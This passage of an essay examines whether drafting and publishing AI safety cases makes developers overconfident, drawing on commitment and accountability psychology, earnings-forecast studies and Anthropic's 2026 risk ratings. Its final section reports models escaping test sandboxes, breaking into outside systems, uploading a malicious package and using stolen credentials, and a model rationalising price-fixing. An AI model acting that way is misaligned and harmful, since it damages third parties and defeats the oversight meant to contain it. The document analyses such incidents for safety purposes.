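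If so, the effect should be fairly weak for a well-paid engineer whose manager told her to write a safety case, since she has an obvious outside reason for what she wrote. Later researchers usually varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their pay, and reported that people changed their minds more when they felt free to refuse.

A large replication did not reproduce that result. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) recreated a 1983 experiment that had found a very large effect with ten people per group. The replication involved 39 laboratories and 4,898 students. At most universities, two groups spent up to five minutes writing arguments for higher tuition fees. The experimenters told one group to write and reminded the other that they could refuse. A third group suggested other policies for the university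 to look into.

The students reminded that they could refuse did feel much freer to do so, but they did not support higher fees any more than those who had simply received instructions. On a nine-point scale of agreement, the two groups averaged 2.60 and 2.66, while the third group averaged 2.14. Writing the arguments therefore raised support by about half a point whether or not students felt free to refuse, and most of the writers still opposed the increase.

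Vaidis and colleagues can't be certain why writing had this effect. The people who argued for higher fees felt more conflicted than the third group, as Festinger would have expected. But among those who felt free to refuse, the most uncomfortable were the least favourable to the increase, which doesn't fit the idea that people change their minds to relieve discomfort. The writers may just have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments.

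For AI developers, the finding about choice may matter more than the mechanism. An engineer who writes a safety case because she was told to can't assume that it won't affect her beliefs. However, the students gave their opinions straight after writing, and nobody then showed them new evidence about tuition fees. The replication therefore shows that beliefs can move towards a written statement, but it doesn't show whether they then resist correction.

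### Staying with a failing decision

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) tested how people respond to bad news after a decision. In the study, 240 students played a financial officer at an imaginary company. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, and the rest learned that another officer had already chosen. All of them then saw five years of results and divided a further $20 million between the divisions.

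Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 people online. The results differ in an important way:

| Average given to the division chosen first, out of $20 million | Staw, 1976 | Dhanda and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice, bad results | $13.1 million | $8.4 million |
| Another officer's choice, bad results | $9.4 million | $7.0 million |
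| Own choice, good results | $9.2 million | $11.5 million |
| Another officer's choice, good results | $8.4 million | $9.0 million |

The students in Staw's study gave the most money to their own failing choice, a pattern psychologists call escalation of commitment. The online participants gave their own failing choice less than half the money, as one would expect from people who had read the results. They still gave it $1.4 million more than people gave to a failing choice made by another officer.

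Some of that extra spending may have been reasonable. People who chose a division presumably saw promise in it, while those who inherited the choice might have disagreed with it from the start. An engineer who defends her own safety case may likewise have good reasons that her successor doesn't know about.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in the *Economics and Business Review* (2021), found that their 365 Polish-speaking participants gave more money to successful divisions, and that it made no difference who had made the first choice. But unlike Staw, they didn't ask the participants who made the first decision to justify it briefly in writing. They dropped this step because Staw's hypothesis didn't mention it and because it might improve people's memory of the case.

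The written justification is the part of Staw's experiment that most resembles a safety case, and it may be what ties people to a decision. The two studies also differ in language and recruitment, so comparing them can't show whether it is. An experiment would have to randomly assign who writes a justification. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a page in an online record of replications, lists another attempt from 2022 with mixed results.

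People sometimes stick with a bad option when they have something real to lose. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) let people earn a lottery ticket by working, then offered to swap it for a clearly better one. Most switched, but about 23% kept the worse ticket. The general tendency to overvalue things one owns explained only about a third of this.

Sleesman and colleagues (2012) combined more than 160 studies of escalation in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*. They found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time, and that a threat to their ego is among the strongest causes. Both apply to someone who has spent months on a safety case and signed it. But a meta-analysis can't fully correct for journals' preference for striking results, and the later replications suggest the older studies overstated the effect of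 personal responsibility.

### Whether an audience makes it worse

Companies publish some of their risk documentation, so it matters whether people revise less when others are watching. Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2017), in *Pride before the fall*, told 105 students they would have to defend a series of investment decisions to a group. Those who had been more confident in their answers to a general-knowledge quiz, whether or not the answers were right, were more willing to keep investing after the expected return had fallen below the cost. When another 121 students made a similar decision in private, the more confident ones put less money into their earlier choice. Across four studies, overconfidence was associated with escalating commitment to an earlier decision only when the decision was public. If this holds for AI developers, those who are overconfident in a published risk estimate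 may be the least likely to revise it.

Readers may also reward developers for standing firm. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) described a chief executive who had nearly finished developing a product when a competitor launched a better one. People thought he had more integrity if he finished the product than if he cut his losses. In a second experiment, with real money, participants entrusted 29% more to someone who had chosen to carry on. A company that stands by a reassuring verdict might similarly look more principled than one that withdraws it, though a regulator who has seen the test results could well judge differently.

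Yet Dorison and colleagues also found that people were no more likely to carry on when they knew someone would see their choice. They suspect people have already absorbed how others would judge them, so an actual observer makes little difference. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, however, reports that participants persisted more when they thought a partner could see their decisions, although the researchers had not predicted this. It remains unclear whether publishing a risk estimate makes it harder to revise than filing it internally.

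### Justifying a decision before or after making it

Expecting to have to justify a judgement to someone else is a different kind of pressure. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), Philip Tetlock gave people the evidence in a murder case in different orders. Most gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict did not, but telling people this only after they had read the evidence made no difference.

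Tetlock and Kim (1987) measured overconfidence in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*. Participants read some of a person's answers to a personality test, predicted the rest and said how sure they were. Those who were told before reading that they would have to explain their predictions were more accurate and less overconfident than those who were told afterwards or never had to explain them.

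How people respond to having to explain their views also depends on the audience and on whether they have already stated a position. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping with Accountability*, asked people for their views on controversial political topics. People who expected to explain themselves to someone whose politics they knew tended to shift towards that person's views. Those who didn't know the person's politics thought in a more complex way and considered more objections. But people who had already stated their position mostly thought of reasons why they had been right.

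Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn that they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know the audience's views. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, and be more interested in how people reached a decision than in what they decided. Even then, more thought isn't always better, since accountable people sometimes give more weight to irrelevant information.

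Many of these experiments were small and used students, like the dissonance studies whose main result failed to replicate, so the true effects may be smaller. The judgements also took minutes, and nobody's job depended on them. But both critics and defenders of safety cases can cite the findings, because having to justify a position can improve an author's thinking or make the author less willing to revise it, depending on when the
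 demand comes.

### When to draft the safety argument

A company should therefore tell its engineers, before they see the main test results, that they will have to justify their assessment, and it should wait for that assessment before deciding whether to release the model. If executives have already announced a launch date, the engineers are mostly justifying a decision that someone else has made. Anthropic's regular risk reports partly have this problem, since they cover models the company has already released.

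People can commit themselves informally, so putting the paperwork in the right order is not enough. An engineer who tells her manager in March that the model looks fine has already taken a position when she starts the safety case in April. European rules require a signatory to find the risk acceptable before going ahead, but they can't stop its executives from making up their minds earlier.

This complicates Feakins and colleagues' advice to start the safety case when design starts. The safety case's author could then be defending the conclusion that the system is safe long before there is much evidence for it. Developers could avoid this by collecting evidence and objections early but leaving the conclusion open until the tests are complete. In principle, a risk report suits this approach better than a safety case.

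It also matters who the engineer writes for. If she writes mainly for a chief executive who wants to launch, Tetlock's results suggest she will lean towards launching. If she writes for a regulator she believes to be hostile, she may exaggerate the risk. She would probably think hardest if she were writing for a knowledgeable reader whose opinion she couldn't guess. She and her colleagues could also write down private estimates before they discuss the model, which should make it easier for any of them to disagree with the group later.

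### Whether regular reissue solves the problem

Defenders of risk documentation can reply that frequent updates make a position easier to revise. Anthropic must publish a new risk report every three to six months, so an engineer who has changed her mind about an estimate can put the new figure in the next report, where readers expect changes, rather than volunteer an embarrassing correction.

This should help a good deal if commitment delays people's revisions but doesn't prevent them. The engineer at the start gave a test result half the weight it deserved, so she raised her estimate from 3% to 6% when she should have raised it to 11%. If another equally worrying result arrives before the next report and she discounts it in the same way, she will reach 11% in that report. Her commitment will have delayed the model's withdrawal by one report, which is much better than preventing it, though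 people could use the model to do harm in the meantime. She will still be badly overconfident, because the two results together warrant an estimate of 33%.

People do seem to change their position when the evidence is clear enough. In the first experiment by Ronay and colleagues, students expected to defend their decisions in front of a group, yet their average willingness to invest fell from 76% to 36% and then 27% as the prospects got worse. AI test results are usually more ambiguous than a stated expected return, so they are easier to explain away.

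Writing down an opinion also makes it harder to forget. Deutsch and Gerard believed that the erasable pad worked partly because students could not misremember their own first answer after seeing everyone else's. Similarly, a board that can see February's estimate can ask why August's is different. If the risk was described only as "low" in February's report, its writers can raise their private estimate considerably and still write "low" in August.

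But a record that makes a reversal visible also makes it more embarrassing. The people who trusted the persistent chief executive were reacting to this kind of consistency. Regularly reissuing the document could even strengthen its author's commitment, if the same person starts from the old text and signs the same conclusion each time.

A company could ask someone else to write each update, since Dhanda and colleagues found that people gave less money to a failing division when another officer had chosen it. But the new author may still feel bound by a colleague's months of work, because *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports that people also persisted more when a partner had put in the effort.

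*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several remedies and found that people put less money into a failing product if they had set minimum targets in advance, or if they expected others to judge how they made the decision rather than how it turned out. Advance targets are promising for AI because they can make commitment a reason to revise. The European code already requires signatories to describe the conditions under which their justification would fail. If an engineer has written that a particular test result would invalidate her argument, and the testers then get that result, she has to change her mind to stay consistent with what she wrote. This works only if the conditions are specific, and an author who is already overconfident may choose conditions she never expects to see.

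Managers who publish earnings forecasts also have to decide every few months whether to revise them, and the actual earnings soon show whether they were right.

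## What earnings guidance shows about published forecasts and private beliefs

Earnings guidance is a company's public forecast of its own results. In February, a company might announce that it expects to earn between $2.80 and $3.00 per share that year. Its executives take questions about the forecast from investors and analysts, and when the year ends everyone can see whether the forecast was right.

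Producing earnings guidance is rather like writing a risk report. Teams across the company supply estimates, and senior executives approve the combined figure and then have to defend it. The big difference is that researchers can check guidance against results. They have also asked managers what results they privately expected.

### Cautious forecasts in narrow ranges

Call, Hribar and colleagues (2023), in *Corporate Managers' Perspectives on Forward-Looking Guidance*, surveyed 357 managers at companies listed in the United States. About 120 of them, all at companies that forecast their earnings, gave their private estimates of how likely earnings were to land within the range they first published. The average estimate was 78.5%, and 88% of these managers said at least 70%. At their companies, earnings had landed in the initial range 31% of the time (21% for annual forecasts and 35% for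 quarterly ones).

Yet few of these managers published forecasts higher than they privately expected. About 36% said their company's internal projection was very likely to be in the upper half of the published range, and 24% said it was very likely to be above the range. Only about 3% said it was very likely to be in the lower half, and 3% said below the range. Call and colleagues add the 36% and the 24% and report that 60% of managers privately expect more than the midpoint they publish. The managers rated each possibility separately, so some may be counted twice and the true share may be a little lower.

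The managers had good reasons to forecast cautiously. Of those asked, 70% thought that falling short of the range would very likely damage the credibility of their later guidance, and 56% expected a significant fall in the share price. One manager, describing "how we play the game," said the company first forecast earnings of $2.90 per share when its internal budget was about $3, then raised the forecast each quarter while leaving room to beat it by three cents.

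A manager can be cautious about the level of earnings and still be overprecise. Suppose she privately expects $2.96 per share and publishes a range of $2.80 to $3.00, whose midpoint of $2.90 is below her private forecast. She is 80% sure that earnings will fall within the range. If the errors in forecasts like hers follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 25 cents, the chance is about 30%. Earnings will be above the range about 44% of the time and below it about 26% of the time. For the chance to be 80%, she would need a range of about $2.64 to $3.28, more than three times as wide.

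Investors would welcome earnings of $3.20 a share, but that would still count as a miss because it is above the manager's range. She put the chance of earnings falling outside that range at only 20%. If they keep coming in above it, she knows less about the company's prospects than she thinks.

A safety engineer could make the same mistake. She might privately put the chance of a serious incident at 3%, publish 4%, and say she is 80% sure that the risk lies between 3% and 5%. If the evidence is compatible with anything from 1% to 15%, her range is far too narrow, even though her published figure is cautious. A reader who notices her caution might even trust the range more.

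Managers who were surer of their forecasts did not have better records. Call and colleagues compared managers' confidence with their companies' results over the previous four years:

| Manager's confidence that earnings will land in the range | Share of managers | Results above the range | Results within the range | Results below the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.7% | 56.3% | 31.2% | 12.4% |
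| 90% | 31.0% | 58.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |
| 80% | 32.5% | 55.2% | 28.6% | 16.2% |
| 70% | 11.9% | 43.7% | 40.2% | 16.1% |

Those four years included the start of the pandemic, but earlier studies of company records also found that earnings fell within the forecast range only about 30% of the time.

Most of the misses were above the range, so the managers may be better calibrated than they appear. Some may have taken the question to be whether the company would meet its guidance, meaning that earnings would at least reach the bottom of the range. The managers in the table were about 85% sure on average, and earnings reached at least the bottom of the range about 83% of the time. At least a dozen managers also seem to have said both that their internal projection was very likely above the range and that they were at least 70% sure earnings would land within it, which is hard to explain unless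 they read the question loosely. Call and colleagues take the answers literally and conclude that managers are miscalibrated.

The difference matters for AI, because no harm results when a model turns out safer than its risk report suggested. If the managers read the question loosely, they were about right on average about the chance of bad news. But investors could learn almost nothing from how sure an individual manager was. Earnings fell short 20% of the time when managers were 90% sure, and 16% of the time when they were 70% sure.

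### The same forecast for two audiences

In Japan, researchers can compare what a company forecasts in public with what it forecasts in confidence. The stock exchanges effectively require listed companies to publish forecasts of their sales and profits. The Ministry of Finance asks for the same forecasts in a confidential survey, and the law forbids officials to use the answers against a company. *How and Why Do Managers Use Public Forecasts to Guide the Market?* (Charoenwong, Kimura and Kwan, 2020) matches the two sets of forecasts for about 1,800 companies a year from 2005 to 2017. It is a working paper, and there appears to be no journal version.

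The confidential and public forecasts were both too optimistic on average, but the public ones were less so. Among forecasts made at least six months ahead, profits fell short of the confidential figure by an average of 0.40% of sales and of the public figure by 0.31%. Sales fell short of the confidential figure by 2.9% and of the public figure by 2.2%. A minority of large shortfalls explains the average for profits, since the median company slightly beat both of its profit forecasts, though it fell short on sales.

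Charoenwong and colleagues found that companies' public profit forecasts were lower than their private forecasts from the same year by about 0.1% of sales. For a company with the sample's median sales (¥35 billion) and median profit (¥1.4 billion), the gap is about ¥36 million, or 2.5% of profit. This is modest, but it fits executives' incentives. Companies that paid their executives more in bonuses were more cautious in public. Executives' pay also tended to rise after cautious forecasts, mainly through bonuses, while ordinary employees' pay rose much less.

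Investors didn't fully allow for the caution in companies' public forecasts. When a company had been more pessimistic in public than in confidence, its share price tended to rise once it announced its results. Readers of AI risk reports would probably find it even harder to correct for a company's slant, because they have far fewer past results to learn from.

The gap reversed when companies needed money. Companies that told the ministry financing was their biggest concern published profit forecasts that were higher than their confidential ones by about 0.6% of sales. A company about to sell new shares gains from a high share price now, even if it disappoints investors later.

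Companies gave different figures in their public and confidential forecasts, even though they made both with the same information at roughly the same time. The two audiences could reward or punish them differently, so this is good evidence that stakes distort published judgements. The confidential forecasts may sometimes have been older than the public ones, but Charoenwong and colleagues found that companies updated the confidential ones more often, so stale figures probably don't explain the gap.

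The stakes are a weaker explanation for the optimism in the confidential forecasts. Companies had little to gain from misleading the ministry, and any that worried about taxes had a reason to predict low profits. Many managers probably believed their optimistic figures. Some may have submitted internal targets, which companies often set high to motivate staff.

An AI regulator could run a similar survey, asking developers for confidential risk estimates that it could not use against them. The full reports that European signatories send to the AI Office don't serve this purpose, because the office can act on them.

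### Overconfidence about forecasts nobody publishes

The Japanese companies all published forecasts, so publishing could in principle have made their managers more optimistic in private. One way to test whether overconfidence requires publishing is to ask executives for forecasts that they never publish.

Every quarter from 2001 to 2011, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (*Managerial Miscalibration*, 2013) asked finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, to forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. The executives gave a best guess, a low figure they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The actual return should have landed between the low and high figures 80% of the time, but it did so 36.3% of the time.

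Bad luck may explain some of this. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return, so the more than 13,300 forecasts amount to at most 40 separate tests. The period also included the 2008 crash. But even in the calmest quarters, the return fell within the forecast range only 59% of the time. The ranges were also far too narrow by a standard that doesn't depend on luck. They were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, while the middle 80% of actual yearly returns spanned 42.2 points.

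These executives wrote no supporting argument and had no public position to defend. Usually only 5% to 8% of the people contacted replied, so the respondents may not be typical. Still, those who were overprecise about the stock market were also overprecise about their own companies' projects, so the problem isn't limited to predicting share prices. An AI executive could well be overprecise about a model's risks before anyone starts on the safety case.

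Managers know far more about their own company's earnings than about the stock market, and they can influence those earnings. Comparing the 36% for these private forecasts with the 31% for published guidance therefore doesn't show that publishing makes little difference. If managers do no better with these advantages, publishing could be doing some harm, or company earnings could be hard to predict.

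### How little executives learn from being wrong

*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) uses 14,800 forecasts from more than 2,800 finance executives. Many of them answered the survey repeatedly, so the researchers could track what those executives did after a miss. Returns fell within the forecast range 31.5% of the time over the whole period, and only 24% of the time in the surveys since mid-2011.

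The executives' best guesses for the market's return averaged about 5% a year, which matched the actual return. The executives were overprecise but not too optimistic, and the same could be true of an AI developer. If so, outsiders who checked its risk estimates only for optimism would miss the problem.

After a miss, executives widened their next range by an average of 2 percentage points, from a starting width of about 12 points. At that rate they would need about 14 misses to match the historical spread of about 41 points. But they widened their ranges less with each miss, and by the ninth they had stopped. Executives who were worst calibrated at the start widened their ranges by only about 3% after a miss, compared with 24% for those who were best calibrated.

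Boutros and colleagues think the executives learned slowly because they started out so sure of their beliefs. Someone who is nearly certain that returns don't vary much will treat a crash as a freak event. People can evidently be slow to learn even without the kind of public commitment that makes them stick with failing decisions.

More feedback and better incentives may help a little. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, rewarded more than 6,000 American firms for accurate forecasts of their own sales over five years and found that the forecasts were biased and overprecise. They then ran four randomised trials. Getting firms to use data better and raising the rewards for accuracy helped modestly, while training firms and encouraging them to think through contingencies had no measurable effect. None of the four made firms more accurate in later rounds. According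 to Stanford's summary of the paper, using more data mainly reduced noise and overprecision, whereas higher rewards made firms less optimistic.

The result for data gives some support to defenders of safety cases, since an author who must find evidence for every claim will probably look at more of it. But the author of a safety case may be choosing evidence to support a conclusion, which the firms were not doing. The benefit also didn't last, so a developer might have to repeat the exercise for every model.

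### Who chooses to publish

American companies can choose whether to give guidance, so the chief executives who give it may have been more confident to begin with. Suppose half of all chief executives are 90% sure of their forecasts, half are 60% sure, and only the surer half publish. Those who publish would be more confident than the average chief executive (90% compared with 75%), even though publishing had not made anyone more confident.

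Hribar and Yang (2016), in *CEO Overconfidence and Management Forecasting*, looked for this kind of selection using two measures of overconfidence. The main measure was whether chief executives kept share options they could have cashed in at a large profit. The other was how often journalists described them as confident or optimistic rather than cautious. Chief executives whom the press called confident were more likely to publish forecasts, but those who kept their options were not.

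Hribar and Yang also found that overconfident chief executives were more likely to miss their own forecasts and gave narrower ranges. However, their two measures of overconfidence were almost uncorrelated (0.04), so at least one is probably poor. One measure is based on whether chief executives hold on to their options, which they may do because they know something good about the company. The other is based on press descriptions, and journalists may call people confident because they are successful.

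Factors other than confidence also influence whether companies give guidance. In the survey by Call and colleagues, 47% of managers at companies that gave no guidance said they would be very concerned about lawsuits if they did, compared with 9% at companies that gave it. Some companies may give no guidance because their lawyers are worried, even if their executives are confident in their forecasts.

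Japanese companies can't choose whether to publish earnings forecasts, so optimists volunteering to publish can't explain why forecasts there are too high. The American state laws on AI similarly require large developers to publish risk documentation, though each developer still chooses who drafts it.

### Narrow ranges as a way to look in control

Executives may also publish a narrow range without believing in it. Hayward and Fitza (2017), in *Pseudo-Precision?*, argue that executives use precise forecasts to appear in control after a setback, such as missing an earlier forecast, underperforming their industry, or making an acquisition that investors disliked. After testing this on 4,728 annual forecasts from 2005 to 2011, they conclude that managing impressions is an important motive for precision, especially when executives predict better results, and that investors generally respond well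 to precise forecasts.

The finance executives did almost the reverse in private. After a miss, they slightly widened their ranges for the stock market, whereas executives who have just missed a public earnings forecast seem to narrow the next one. The comparison is loose because the two groups were forecasting different things. But if executives become less sure after a setback and still publish a narrower range, they are misleading others rather than deceiving themselves.

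Companies' behavior early in the pandemic also suggests that they dislike publishing wide ranges, even when they have an excellent excuse for being uncertain. Of the managers whom Call and colleagues asked about the spring of 2020, 44% said that their company had withdrawn its existing guidance, and only 6% said that it had widened the range.

A developer legally required to publish a risk assessment can't withdraw it. It could give a range wide enough to reflect its uncertainty, but it may worry that this would make it look as if it doesn't understand its own model. It could also give a narrow range that nobody at the company quite believes, or use a word like "low" instead of giving a range. Investors have apparently rewarded precision in earnings forecasts that were usually wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about rewarding it in risk reports.

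### Whether issuing guidance changes managers' minds

Hayward and Fitza also suggest that issuing a precise forecast helps convince executives that they are in control. They draw on psychological experiments in which people who gave more precise answers felt more confident and authoritative. If the same is true of executives, those who publish a narrow range to impress investors could become more confident in it themselves. Hayward and Fitza did not test this in companies.

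Research on earnings guidance shows a good deal about the difference between published and private confidence, but almost nothing about whether publishing causes private overconfidence, which none of the studies tests. Call and colleagues asked managers for their private beliefs only once. Charoenwong and colleagues had repeated confidential forecasts, but only from companies that also published.

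To find out whether publishing forecasts changes what managers believe, researchers would need a comparison group of managers who publish none. The Japanese ministry also surveys unlisted companies, which don't have to publish forecasts, so its records might provide a rough comparison. But unlisted companies differ from listed ones in many ways, so it would probably be better to follow the same companies as they go public, although companies have strong reasons for optimism then.

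### Why AI developers may be less cautious

A finance chief who publishes a forecast every quarter can check 40 of them against results after ten years. An AI developer that estimates the yearly risk of a catastrophe could hardly tell from ten years without a catastrophe whether its estimates were right. Finance executives improved very little even with regular feedback, so there isn't much reason to expect AI developers to correct themselves with almost none.

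The lack of feedback probably also makes developers less cautious in what they publish. Managers forecast lower earnings than they expect because investors will notice a shortfall within months. If a developer's risk estimate is too reassuring, quite possibly nobody will ever find out, so the developer has less reason to leave a margin for error, and it still gains from launching the model on time. AI developers that need to raise money may therefore behave more like the Japanese companies that needed finance, whose public forecasts were more optimistic than their confidential ones. The comparison is limited because investors care more directly about a profit forecast than about a risk report.

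Even when a forecast can be checked against a result, the forecaster may have influenced that result. Charoenwong and colleagues found that companies with cautious public forecasts were more likely to invest less than planned and to adjust their accounts, apparently to make sure they reached the published figure. This may be why their public forecasts were more accurate than their confidential ones. *Management Forecasts*, a theoretical article in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, similarly describes managers who change how they run the business and report its earnings to reduce their forecast errors.

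An AI developer that publishes a prediction that a safeguard will hold can make it come true by improving the safeguard, which is a benefit of publishing, or by choosing an easier test. A good record of predictions is therefore much better evidence of calibration when someone outside the company runs the tests. AI developers have published some judgements that others can check within months, such as whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or whether a safeguard will stop determined attackers.

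## How AI developers' published risk judgements have held up

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published at least seven ratings of the risk that one of its models, acting on its own, sabotages an organisation that relies on it and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model that helps with safety research could distort the results. Outsiders can compare what Anthropic wrote each time with what it learned afterwards.

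### From "very low" to "low"

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) gave the first rating in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judging the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". They mainly assessed Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when they began drafting. The full report (Anthropic, 2025) focused on evidence up to 20 August, so the rating relied mainly on evidence that was at least two months old when the report appeared in late October.

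Bowman and colleagues were only "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals, and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. Together, two such claims can still justify being very confident that the model won't deliberately carry out such sabotage, because that would take both the goals and the ability. If they were 80% sure of each claim and the doubts were independent, there would be only a 4% chance that both were wrong (0.2 × 0.2). In the chatbot safety case, by contrast, every sub-claim had to hold, so doubt about any of them reduced confidence in the conclusion.

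The doubts about sabotage may well be connected, though, because a model that is good at hiding its actions could also hide its goals from testers. Bowman and colleagues relied on the two claims and also examined the most likely routes to sabotage one by one.

Anthropic later called the danger "misalignment in high-stakes settings", but its ratings continued as follows:

| Date | Main model assessed | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
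|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |

In February, Anthropic gave its rating in a report on Opus 4.6 and repeated it later that month in its first full Risk Report. The Opus 4.6 document was titled a risk report, but its opening sentence said it "argues" that the model poses no significant risk of this kind. As in the August report discussed earlier, Anthropic still argued for a reassuring conclusion despite the change of format.

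In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) still rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low" but said it had risen. Anthropic also disclosed errors it had found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors posed significant risks with this model, but warned that the same level of rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

For part of June, Anthropic's document on Mythos 5 put the risk at "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later section. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. The inconsistency was probably a slip, but an outsider could not have used real-world events to tell which label was right. Seven weeks later, Anthropic adopted "low".

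Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company attributed the August increase to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported an assessment of "very low", but it had become less certain.

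That position can be consistent. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% if the company's argument is sound and 4% if it isn't. With a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, the overall risk is about 0.3%. If the incidents raise that chance to 15%, the overall risk rises to about 0.7%, even though the argument itself hasn't changed.

Senior people at Anthropic disagreed about whether to raise the rating. The disagreement became public because the company had one of its models review the draft, with access to internal messages, and published the review. People within the company evidently differed in how confident they were, which readers could not have guessed from the word "low".

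In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thinks a risk rating of "low" would have been right even if he had accepted all of Anthropic's arguments. But he complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objection without changing its conclusion. For instance, it accepts that many of its claims would fail if its models were good at acting covertly. Confirmation bias could explain this, but an author can also reasonably decide that an objection is too unlikely to change the conclusion.

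Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 kept the rating at "low" in September, although the company found the model somewhat better at acting covertly than its predecessors.

### Other ratings and a moved threshold

Between February and September, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from automated AI research from "very low" to "low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that the February report didn't adequately support "very low". By August, the company's clearest tests could no longer detect improvements in its models. Axios quotes the company as saying that this made it less confident in its assessment of the unreleased model. An overconfident company might have taken the flat scores as a sign that its models had stopped improving.

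The record on novel biological and chemical weapons is harder to judge because Anthropic changed its threshold in May 2026. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people develop such weapons. The new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic said this version better tracked the danger it had in mind.

In August Anthropic found that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it might well have had to report that they had crossed the threshold. In its February report, Anthropic had said that Opus 4.6 could not give well-resourced groups this kind of help. The August finding doesn't show that this was wrong, because Anthropic had more capable models by then.

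Mowshowitz now expects leading developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a model as over the threshold if it is obviously dangerous but technically falls short. If he is right, outsiders can learn something from a company's decisions but little from a statement that a model is below a threshold.

### A rating that Anthropic took back

The clearest example of an overly reassuring published rating concerns known biological and chemical weapons. In February, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make such a weapon as "very low but not negligible", partly because it had filters that block dangerous requests. In August, it disclosed that the filters had not covered the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models to help train them.

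The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges in that time. Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low".

The gap doesn't seem to have caused any harm. Anthropic had a model search the messages, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tested the models' limits. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

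The February report did not consider the contractor platforms. A disinterested reader of the same evidence might also have arrived at "very low", in which case the rating was wrong but not overconfident. A more suspicious reader might have asked whether the filters covered everyone who used the models, as the reviewer in the chatbot example asked about web search.

This counts against the view that writing exposes weak points. Anthropic wrote a report about these safeguards when it activated them in May 2025, and Karnofsky credits that work with showing the company its biggest weaknesses. But neither that report nor the later February Risk Report caught the gap. On the other hand, the August report gave Anthropic an obvious place to publish a correction, and the company added that other undiscovered problems of this kind now seemed more likely.

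### Break-ins during safety tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected.

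In the most worrying incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it before the library removed it about an hour later. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get into its database.

Anthropic published its first account on 30 July, six days after identifying the incidents. It considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. It was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped its attack once it realised the target was real.

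In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. The newest model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it usually carried on when the researchers reran parts of the incident.

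Anthropic's July account was too confident in its explanation of the incidents, and the company corrected it within weeks. Anthropic attributes the mistake to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. Wishful thinking may also have played a part, because the explanation reflected well on its models. But the July post was an accident report written in a few days, so it is weak evidence of how months of work on a safety case would affect a developer's confidence.

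Anthropic blames the incidents on two tendencies, biased reasoning and recklessness, and its earlier documents had described milder forms of both. For example, it had reported that its Claude Fable 5 model found reasons to join in price-fixing during a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of anything this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that had no intended solution within the test's limits.

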